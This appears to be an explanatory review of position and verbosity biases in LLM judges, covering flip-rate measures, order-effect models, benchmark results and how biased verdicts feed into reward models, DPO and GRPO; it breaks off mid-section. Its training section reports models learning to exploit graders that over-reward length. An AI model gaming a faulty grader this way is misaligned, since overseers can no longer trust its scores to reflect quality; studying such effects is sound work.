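# Position and verbosity biases in LLM judges, and how training on synthetic pairs changes them

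## What does a language model do when it judges two answers?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives a question with one or more answers and writes an assessment of them. Researchers turned to LLM judges because open-ended questions have no answer key, older automatic metrics mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. GPT-4, the strongest judge it tested, agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. The paper also found that the order and length of the answers can sway a judge's verdict, two faults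 that researchers have studied ever since.

### One judgment, step by step

In a pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a single text containing instructions, a question and two answers, and names the better answer, or a tie where the instructions allow it. Zheng and colleagues begin their prompt by instructing the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short comparison before deciding. They also instruct it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Depth and detail usually take up space, so those criteria conflict with the instruction to ignore length. The user's question follows these instructions, and then the two answers, labelled A and B. The model then writes its comparison and ends with A, B or C (a tie) in a fixed format that a script can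 extract.

In one published example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. One came from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, and each had seven bullet points. GPT-4 wrote that both were helpful, but that the answer in slot A was more detailed and covered dress code and language, which the other answer left out. It chose A, and everything in its explanation was accurate.

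Behind the letter stands a probability. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the verdict is one more token. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, read these probabilities at the point where the letter is due and computed

$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}.$$

Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both make A the more likely letter, so the letter alone doesn't show that a small shift would reverse the first result but not the second.

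Which verdicts the judge can give is also a design choice. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts with two options (A or B), three (A, B or a tie) and four (A, B, a tie between good answers or a tie between bad ones). With only two options, a judge that finds no difference in quality must still pick an answer on some other basis.

### Scoring one answer at a time

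In pointwise scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair when there are many candidates. Twenty answers to a question need only 20 scores, but they make 190 pairs, or 380 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues noted that scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. However, a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether the winner is good, since A can beat B when both are bad.

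Pointwise scoring shows the judge one answer at a time, so there is no slot A or B and position bias in the sense used here cannot arise. Length can still sway the score, and the raw scores are still not trustworthy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats raw judge estimates as generally biased in both pointwise and pairwise formats and calls for human-labelled data to correct them.

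A reward model also takes one answer at a time, but it outputs only a score, without an explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes it as a learned function, often built from a pretrained language model, that maps a question and an answer to a single number meant to reflect human preference or some other measure of quality. The model receives no instruction to ignore length, so any effect of length on the score comes from the training examples.

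### Two biases, and two that resemble them

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a user asks how to get coffee out of a cotton shirt. One answer recommends cold water and dish soap, the other recommends cold water and white vinegar, and they are equally good. A judge that favors the first position picks the soap answer when it comes first, but switches to the vinegar answer when the order is reversed.

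The etiquette question is a real case of this. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-4 reversed its verdict and praised the other answer as more detailed, citing its points about titles and eye contact. Those points were real too, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to detect position bias. Two answers of similar quality each contain something the other lacks, and a judge can write a fluent justification for either verdict.

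Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a tendency to choose the longer answer when the extra length adds no quality. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One answer is "100 °C", and the other gives the same figure, repeats it in different words and adds that boiling points are useful to know. A judge that picks the second answer shows the bias. But if the user had also asked why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and only the longer answer explained it, picking that answer would have been correct. Counting how often a judge picks the longer answer is therefore not enough to establish verbosity bias, although two contradictory verdicts on the same pair are enough to show that the judgment is unstable.

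Two other biases can be mistaken for verbosity bias. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to overrate answers that it wrote itself. Wataoka and colleagues link it to low perplexity, which means that the judge can easily predict the text, whoever wrote it. Style bias is a tendency to choose an answer for its surface form, such as bullet points, headings or a confident tone, regardless of its content. Bullet points and headings make an answer longer, and a judge that writes long answers and prefers its own will appear to prefer long ones. An experiment on verbosity therefore has to hold style and authorship constant.

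### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, in random order. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). In Chatbot Arena, human users compare two anonymous models, and the site converts their votes into ratings.

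Behind many such ratings stands the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every contestant a score $s$ and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference of the scores:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. In this model, only the scores matter, an assumption that both biases violate. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a constant $\gamma$ for the slot, along with terms for length and for a judge's affinity to particular models. Without those other terms, the log-odds that A wins are $s_A - s_B + \gamma$ when A comes first and $s_A - s_B - \gamma$ when it comes second. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's and $\gamma$ is 0.8, A wins 79% of the time from the first slot and 43% from the second. The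 likelier verdict changes with the order whenever the quality gap is smaller than $\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ is enough to flip closer pairs.

Verdicts also serve as labels for training other models. A judge marks one answer in a pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and a developer trains on thousands of such pairs. Pan and colleagues note that AI labels cost far less than human ones but carry the labeller's position bias and self-preference. Developers can use the pairs to fit a reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, by adjusting the model's parameters until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

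Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It raises the probability that the model in training writes the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, each relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected texts, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the current model and the frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with changes in log-probability in place of scores.

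The third use is as a reward during reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a number for each and shifts toward what earned more. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for this. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers get a reward of 1 and two get 0, the six each have an advantage of about +0.58 and the two about −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

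Developers also train judges with these methods. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the desired output for each example prompt, token by token. For a judge, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the desired output is the right verdict, often preceded by an explanation. DPO compares two written judgments of the same pair of answers, one ending in the right verdict and the other in the wrong verdict. In GRPO, the judge writes several judgments and receives a reward for each correct one.

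### Why a systematic error matters more than a random one

If a judge reverses its verdict at random in a share $e$ of cases, a true win rate $w$ is measured as $w(1-2e) + e$. With $e$ at 10%, a true win rate of 70% becomes 66%. These errors shrink the gaps between models but keep their order as long as $e$ is below one half, and more questions make the estimate steadier. But if the judge favours long answers, a verbose model with a true win rate of 50% may get 60%, and a thousand further questions will only make the 60% look more precise. Katoch and colleagues make this objection to leaderboards that address doubts about their judges by running more comparisons. Position bias causes the same problem when models don't appear equally often in each slot. In the MT-Bench comparisons that Katoch and colleagues reanalysed, claude-v1 was in the second slot far more often than the first, and the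 reverse was true of llama-13b, so any preference for a slot would look like a difference in quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found biased win rates even with the newer judges GPT-4.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, and showed that using raw verdicts could change the ranking of models.

The difference between random and consistent errors matters more in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever a faulty judge scores too highly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced errors into the reward for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Errors that consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong answer could stall learning or ruin the model, and the initial error rate did not predict which would happen. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly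 concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, although random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

Graders can easily over-reward length. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions, with rewards from LLM judges and other graders. When a judge wrongly accepted one particular answer, the trained model memorised it for that question, but almost nothing carried over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the trained model also gave long answers to new questions in 8 of 8 runs. Their explanation is that the form of an answer does not depend on the question. These graders scored one answer at a time, so the result is direct evidence about verbosity bias but provides none about position bias.

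Systematic errors are not always worse than random ones. In experiments with reward models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a uniform shift of the preference labels barely changed accuracy, probably because such a shift favours no particular kind of answer. Random label noise had a larger effect. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs, was 80% with a quarter of the labels corrupted and 72% with three quarters. Similarly, in GRPO, a bonus that every answer in the group receives cancels out when the mean is subtracted, but a bonus for longer answers does not. A systematic error does harm when it is tied to a feature that the model in training can pick up. A model that writes answers controls their length but not the position in which they are shown, while a model in training as a judge sees both and can learn to rely on either.

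### The test sets

Two common test sets compare the models that write the answers. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories from writing to mathematics. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users asked an early public chatbot.

The others test the judge, by giving it pairs for which the better answer is already known:

- LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), has 419 pairs, of which 319 are adversarial: the worse answer departs from the instruction but often looks better on the surface.
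- RewardBench pairs a chosen with a rejected answer for each prompt, in categories that include difficult chat, safety and reasoning.
- JudgeBench, which *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced, labels hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding by objective correctness; *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) counts 350 pairs written by GPT-4-class models and 270 by Claude-3-class models.
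- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines human votes from Chatbot Arena with answers whose correctness a program can check.

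## How is position bias measured, and how large is it?

The standard test has the judge compare the same two answers twice, the second time in reverse order. A judge that responds only to the answers' content picks the same winner both times. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case where swapping the answers changes which one the judge prefers. The flip rate is the share of pairs with a flip, and consistency is the share without one.

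### Counting flips

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and must always name a winner. On 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times. On 24 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and on the other 6 it picks whichever comes second, so its flip rate is 30%. The first slot wins once on each of the 70 stable pairs and twice on each of the 24, which gives it 118 of the 200 judgments, or 59%.

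In general, if $F$ is the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice and $S$ the share on which the second slot wins twice,

$$P(\text{first slot wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - S}{2}.$$

The distance from one half, 0.09 in the example, measures how far the judge leans toward one slot. This lean depends on the difference between $F$ and $S$, while the flip rate is their sum. If the 30 flips had split 15 to 15, the lean would have been zero, but three in ten verdicts would still have changed with the order. Reporting only the lean can therefore make a judge look more stable than it is.

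Some flips have nothing to do with order. A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs on average, with equal numbers in each direction, so the split between the slots helps distinguish position bias from noise in a way the flip rate alone cannot. In the example, the flips split 24 to 6. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 700 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An even split may come from noise, or from a judge that favours the first slot on some questions and the second on others.

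Repeating a prompt without swapping the answers gives an estimate of the noise. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this for 25 judges to study how rewording the instruction changes verdicts. On pairs from MT-Bench, Mistral's Magistral Small changed its verdict on 6.5% of exact repeats, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. If swapping the answers changed 6% of verdicts, that would be evidence of an order effect in the Llama model but could be noise alone in the Mistral one.

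Repeatability alone doesn't show that a judge is fair, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. Among the judges tested for repeatability in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Qwen 3 8B had both the highest score, 0.992 out of 1, and the largest bias toward one answer position, 0.192.

If the pairs have labels, the experimenter can also check whether the verdicts are right. If 60 of the 70 stable verdicts in the example name the better answer, the position-consistent accuracy, which is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, is 60%. The other 10 stable verdicts are wrong in both orders, so a judge can be consistent and still judge poorly. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, is 75%, because the judge is right in exactly one order on each of the 30 flipped pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer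 has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a position-consistent accuracy of zero, while one that picks at random is expected to get 50% and 25%.

Ties complicate all of these measures. If a judge picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, its verdict has changed but its preference has not reversed. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of judges on answers that contain advertising, counts every change of verdict as an error, including changes to or from a tie. Other experimenters drop ties before computing any measure. The same judge will usually have a higher flip rate when changes involving ties count, so rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat ties similarly.

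Running every comparison in both orders doubles the compute. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested whether a flip in the judge's verdict can be predicted from one order alone. It fitted a linear classifier to the judge's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a text. In all four judges tested, the classifier predicted flips on new pairs better than a baseline without activations. Training the classifier still required verdicts in both orders.

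### Separating the effect of order from quality

Flip counts mix two things, the strength of the judge's preference for a slot and the closeness of the answers. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, separate them with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that has the same form as Katoch and colleagues' formula with a slot constant. Each judge gets its own order effect $b$:

$$\text{logit}\, p = s_i - s_j + a \cdot b.$$

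Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers contestant $i$ to contestant $j$, $\text{logit}\, p$ is its log-odds, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the contestants' scores, and $a$ is +1 when $i$ comes first and −1 when it comes second. The judge favours the first slot when $b$ is positive and the second when $b$ is negative.

Suppose model A's answers beat model B's in 80% of comparisons when they come first and 50% when they come second. The odds of A winning are 4 to 1 in the first order and 1 to 1 in the second, so the log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Half their difference is the order effect, $b = 0.69$. Their average, also 0.69, is the quality gap. Since $e^{0.69}$ is 2, coming first doubles an answer's odds of winning and coming second halves them. Without the order effect, A's odds would be 2 to 1, a win probability of 66.7%.

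The plain average of 80% and 50% is 65%, which is slightly too low. Cai and colleagues prove that such an average lies closer to 50% than the corrected probability does whenever there is both an order effect and a difference in quality. The error grows with $b$. If the quality gap stayed the same and $b$ were 2.35, the model would win 95% of comparisons from the first slot and 16% from the second, for an average of 56%. The average still identifies the better contestant but understates the margin.

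Closer pairs flip more easily, and the formula gives the size of the difference. With $b$ fixed at 0.69, the win probabilities are:

| Odds from quality alone | No order effect | In the first slot | In the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 to 1 | 95.2% | 97.6% | 90.9% |

Moving from the second slot to the first raises an answer's chance of winning by 33 percentage points when the two answers are evenly matched, and by 7 points when it is much stronger than the other. The flip rate therefore depends on the test pairs as well as the judge, and the same judge will flip more often when more of the pairs contain answers of similar quality.

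An experiment can sometimes estimate $b$ without showing every pair in both orders. Take three models, X, Y and Z, and suppose that X always comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The log-odds that the model in the first slot wins add up to

$$(s_X - s_Y + b) + (s_Y - s_Z + b) + (s_Z - s_X + b) = 3b,$$

and the scores cancel. But if some models always come first and the others always second, the experiment cannot separate $b$ from quality. Raising the scores of the models that come first and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

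Cai and colleagues applied the model to about 410,000 judgments by 21 judges, 18 of them open-weight models and 3 commercial ones. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another set of answers with human labels, and every judge saw every pair in both orders. The estimates of $b$ varied substantially in size and in sign, with some judges favouring the first slot and others the second. Judges with larger effects generally flipped more often. The five that flipped most on Chatbot Arena included a DeepSeek-R1 model with only 1.5 billion parameters, but also Mistral Small 3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the problem is not confined to the smallest models. Before fitting the model, they dropped ties, which made up about 7% of the judgments on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench and 11% on PandaLM. They note that this may discard some of the order effect, since a judge can declare ties more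 often in one order than in the other.

They then took the five judges that flipped most and removed 95% of their judgments in one of the two orders. Rankings that ignored the order predicted human preferences much worse than before, while rankings that included $b$ remained stable.

### The first measurements

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues built a deliberately difficult test of position bias from MT-Bench. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, with some randomness in the sampling, which produced pairs of similar answers. Three LLM judges then compared each pair in both orders, with ties allowed. Zheng and colleagues also renamed the assistants in one version of the prompt to test whether a judge was responding to an answer's position or to the name "Assistant A".

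| Judge | Prompt | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

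GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three. It gave consistent verdicts on 52 of the 80 pairs, favoured the first slot on 24 and favoured the second on 4. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on three quarters of the pairs, but after the renaming it favoured the second more often than the first. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for a name, whereas renaming made little difference to GPT-4. An ordinary swap test cannot distinguish a preference for a slot from a preference for its label, because each slot always has the same label.

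These rates are a poor guide to how often the same judges would flip on ordinary pairs, because order has the most influence when answers are hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two answers here were very similar and that even humans could not always distinguish them.

Later studies found position bias in more judges. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, found an order effect strong enough to need explicit correction, according to a summary by Bellibatlu and colleagues. The same summary says that *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, covered twelve judges and more than 100,000 evaluations. It found that position bias is a stable property of each model and is most harmful when the answers are close in quality. Norman and colleagues put the flip rates in these two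 studies at 25% to 50%.

### The claim that eight of nine judges always choose A

One recently cited figure for position bias needs correction because it appears to come from an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which had a design fault. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper with the same main title), cites *JudgeSense* for the finding that eight of nine judges show "always-A" behaviour in pairwise comparisons, which would be an extreme position bias.

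Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that that version put the correct answer first in every pairwise item. A judge that always chose correctly would have answered A every time, and so would a judge that always picked A without reading the answers. Most judges received a perfect score for stability under rewording, but this was not evidence of either ability or bias. The researchers withdrew the benchmark after review and rebuilt it from sets with human labels. The new version presents each pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers A is right exactly half the time. Its main results concern changes in wording, and the figure of eight in nine should not count as a measurement of position bias.

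Norman and colleagues report that RewardBench always lists the chosen answer first, and they randomised the order before testing their judges. Without randomisation, a preference for the first position would raise a judge's accuracy.

### Why identical answers are a weak test

Soumik argues that position bias is now negligible, and suggests improved instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) as the likely reason. He tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on 50 pairs of identical answers. His score, the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, was at most 0.04 for every judge, or a surplus of two verdicts out of 50.

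Testing judges on identical answers cannot show that newer models have lost their position bias, because the judges could declare a tie, which is the obvious response to two copies of one text. Zheng and colleagues report that their 2023 judges, including Claude-v1, always returned a tie for identical answers, even though the same judges were only 24% to 65% consistent on similar ones.

Identical answers would be a sensitive test of position bias if the judge had to name a winner. Their quality gap is zero, which is where order has the most influence in the order-effect model, and a judge with $b = 0.69$ would pick the first copy two times out of three. Allowing ties makes the test less sensitive, because the judge only has to recognise that the texts match. That isn't possible with two different answers of similar quality, like those about Japanese etiquette, so the judge has to decide which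 difference matters more.

Norman and colleagues tested the same five models on MT-Bench, where the answers differ. They measured how far the first slot's win share was from one half. If there are no ties, doubling this distance makes it comparable to Soumik's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 again showed almost no lean toward either slot, with doubled values of 0.004 and 0.016. The doubled values were 0.09 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So Soumik's conclusion holds for two of his five judges, at least with regard to the lean, and fails most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which he recommends as the best value.

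Ties may partly explain the smaller of these values. If a tie counts as a comparison that the first slot did not win, a judge with no preference for either slot and 10% ties would score 0.05 on Norman and colleagues' measure, or 0.10 when doubled. Their figures for Llama 3.3 70B hint at this problem. Its lean of 0.057 implies a flip rate of at least 11.4% when the judge must name a winner, but they report 7.7%. Ties are a less plausible explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose value would require ties on a quarter of all comparisons. None of the 21 judges that Cai and colleagues kept in their analysis declared ties on more than 14.5% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

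### Judges released in 2025 and 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including several models released only weeks earlier. Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. It was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers had predicted that the last three would stay below 0.05 because these models can reason at length before they answer, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, however, because the researchers had switched it off in all three to keep the judges comparable.

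Flip rates were also measured for 16 of the judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder. The rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower flip rates on JudgeBench, at 0.58 times their rates on MT-Bench.

The order-effect model could explain this divergence. The scores in the formula are the judge's own, so two answers are close whenever the judge scores them similarly, even if one contains a plain error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the JudgeBench labels on about 96% of pairs, and they probably scored the correct answer clearly higher. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini agreed on about 67%. On many pairs they could not distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one, so the order of the answers could determine the verdict.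 MT-Bench labels record human preferences, which are less clear-cut even for a strong judge.

Some of the apparent progress from GPT-4's 65% consistency in 2023 to the 9% flip rate is due to the newer pairs being easier to tell apart. The 2023 test used two answers from one model, while the ordinary MT-Bench comparisons that Norman and colleagues used compare answers from different models.

In other tests from 2026, the strongest of these judges flipped often. In *LLMAdBench*, an average of 27% to 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts changed when they should not have, as did 30% to 32% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The share ranged from 12% to 47% depending on what the judge had to assess. These figures include changes to and from a tie, so they are higher than a flip rate that counts only reversals. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on nearly a third of the comparisons here, although it had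 almost no lean on MT-Bench. A judge can show both results if its flips divide about equally between the slots, or if order affects it on one kind of material and not on the other.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests judges on a harder task with a known answer. The judge compares the design of a machine-learning study with a copy that contains a planted flaw, and should prefer the original. Many models changed their choice when the order was swapped. For most of these models, the errors mainly favored one position, which is evidence against noise as the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects.

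The experimenters then took the cases in which a model was right in exactly one order and had Claude Opus 4.7 classify whether the explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw. The explanation did so in 92% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of these correct choices were therefore not just lucky guesses. The model could find the flaw, but it still chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. These cases do not fit well with the idea that order only breaks ties between answers the judge cannot tell apart. However, the classification depends on a grader from the same company as several of the judges.

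When the original design came second, several models also reported less confidence and wrote longer chains of reasoning before deciding. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and visible in GPT-5.5, but much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In GPT-5.5 and four Claude models (Opus 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), the reasoning was longer even on items where the stated confidence was the same in both orders, so lower confidence does not fully explain the extra length.

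### The direction changes with the task

Early tests mostly found a preference for the first slot, but newer ones often find a preference for the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated order effects for three judges on SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings. The effects were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means a preference for the second slot. If these effects enter the model as $b$ does in the formula above, the first of two equally good summaries would win 47%, 36% and 9% of the time, respectively.

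The raw counts agree with the estimates. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent cases. It chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of them and the first slot in both orders in one. The second-slot and first-slot counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The remaining cases fitted neither pattern. Norman and colleagues had measured a lean of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, so its small lean on that set of pairs did not predict its extreme lean on this one.

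GPT-4o-mini's position bias may run in a different direction on other tests than on SummEval. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is well within chance. These counts are evidence of position bias only if the better answers are equally common in both slots, and 29 questions is a small sample, so the contrast with SummEval is suggestive at most.

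Such variation is a problem for any correction that assigns a judge a single order effect. Cai and colleagues simulated a mild form of it, in which the effect differed from pair to pair. Their method recovered each judge's average effect fairly well, with a typical error of 0.11 at the highest level of variation, compared with 0.04 when the effect was constant. But the simulated deviations were designed to cancel out within each judge. If a judge instead has a weak position bias on chat answers and a strong one on summaries, a correction estimated from the chat answers would leave most of the bias on the summaries in place.

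## How is verbosity bias measured, and when is choosing the longer answer a mistake?

A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be picking the better one. Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when they tested GPT-4 in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They had the chatbot Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three prompts, one of which asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, in both orders. It tended to choose the longer one, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. Saito and colleagues did not count this as verbosity bias, because the longer answers may have been more helpful.

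Longer answers are not reliably better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which verbose answers were often less accurate than concise ones, and verbosity correlated with signs that the model was uncertain. So to show verbosity bias, an experimenter needs a standard for which answer the judge should have chosen. Researchers have variously added text they know is worthless, compared the judge's choices with people's, adjusted for length statistically, and measured how much information an answer contains.

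### Padding an answer without adding content

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the new list before the original one. A judge failed the test if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). These failures are clear mistakes even without human labels, because a reader gains nothing from reading the same list twice.

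This test is clear but narrow. Saito and colleagues object that it covers only questions answered with lists. It also used only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. Repetition is probably the easiest kind of padding to notice, so a judge could pass this test and still favour an answer full of generalities or background the user didn't need.

### Using human choices as the standard

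For a broader test, Saito and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared two conversations with an assistant and chose the more helpful one. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made the same comparisons, and both agreed with the human more often when the human had chosen the longer text.

The researchers turned this into a measure by subtracting one error rate from another:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose longer}).$$

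If a judge disagrees with the human on 50% of the pairs where the human chose the shorter answer and on 20% of the pairs where the human chose the longer one, its bias is 0.30. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, one that always picks the shorter answer scores −1, and one that flips a coin scores about 0. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4 scored 0.328, a considerable verbosity bias even though it had nearly passed the repeated-list test.

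A judge that reproduced every human choice would score zero, even if the humans usually chose the longer answer, as they tended to in HH-RLHF. The score therefore measures how much more the judge favours long answers than humans do, and it cannot show whether humans favour them too much. Saito and colleagues accept this limitation because they were studying judges as a replacement for human labellers, where the goal is to match human choices.

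Saito and colleagues also note that the formula sorts pairs only by which answer is longer, so an answer one word longer counts the same as one three times as long. Suppose a judge agrees with humans often when the lengths differ greatly and rarely when they are similar, and this pattern is the same whichever answer the human chose. The two error rates are then equal and the score is zero, although the judge's agreement depends heavily on the difference in length. They recommend plotting agreement against that difference alongside the score.

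A judge that ignores length can also score above zero. If longer answers are usually better, the cases in which the shorter one wins tend to be close, and judges make more mistakes on close cases. Suppose that quality gaps follow a normal distribution, the longer answer is better in 69% of pairs, and humans always choose correctly. Suppose also that the judge's estimate of each gap has a random error as large as the spread of the gaps themselves. The judge is then wrong on 29% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better and on 21% of the others, which gives a score of 0.08. This is far below GPT-4's 0.328, so noise of this kind is unlikely to explain the original results, but it could explain a small positive score.

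*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies nearly the same measure to judges that compare answers about images. It takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is preferred. This equals the formula above when there are no ties. The paper's main subject is a related bias toward the more informative answer, even when that answer is wrong. On one test set, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers removed pairs to raise that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

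If the longer answer is correct in 70% of a test set's pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer has an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports it separately for pairs where the shorter answer is correct.

### Adjusting for length statistically

Leaderboards need a method that works on answers of any length, without new human labels for each model. In a test on AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while keeping the necessary information. The raw win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, the leaderboard's baseline model, ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on this instruction.

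Their correction is a logistic regression, fitted to the judge's verdicts:

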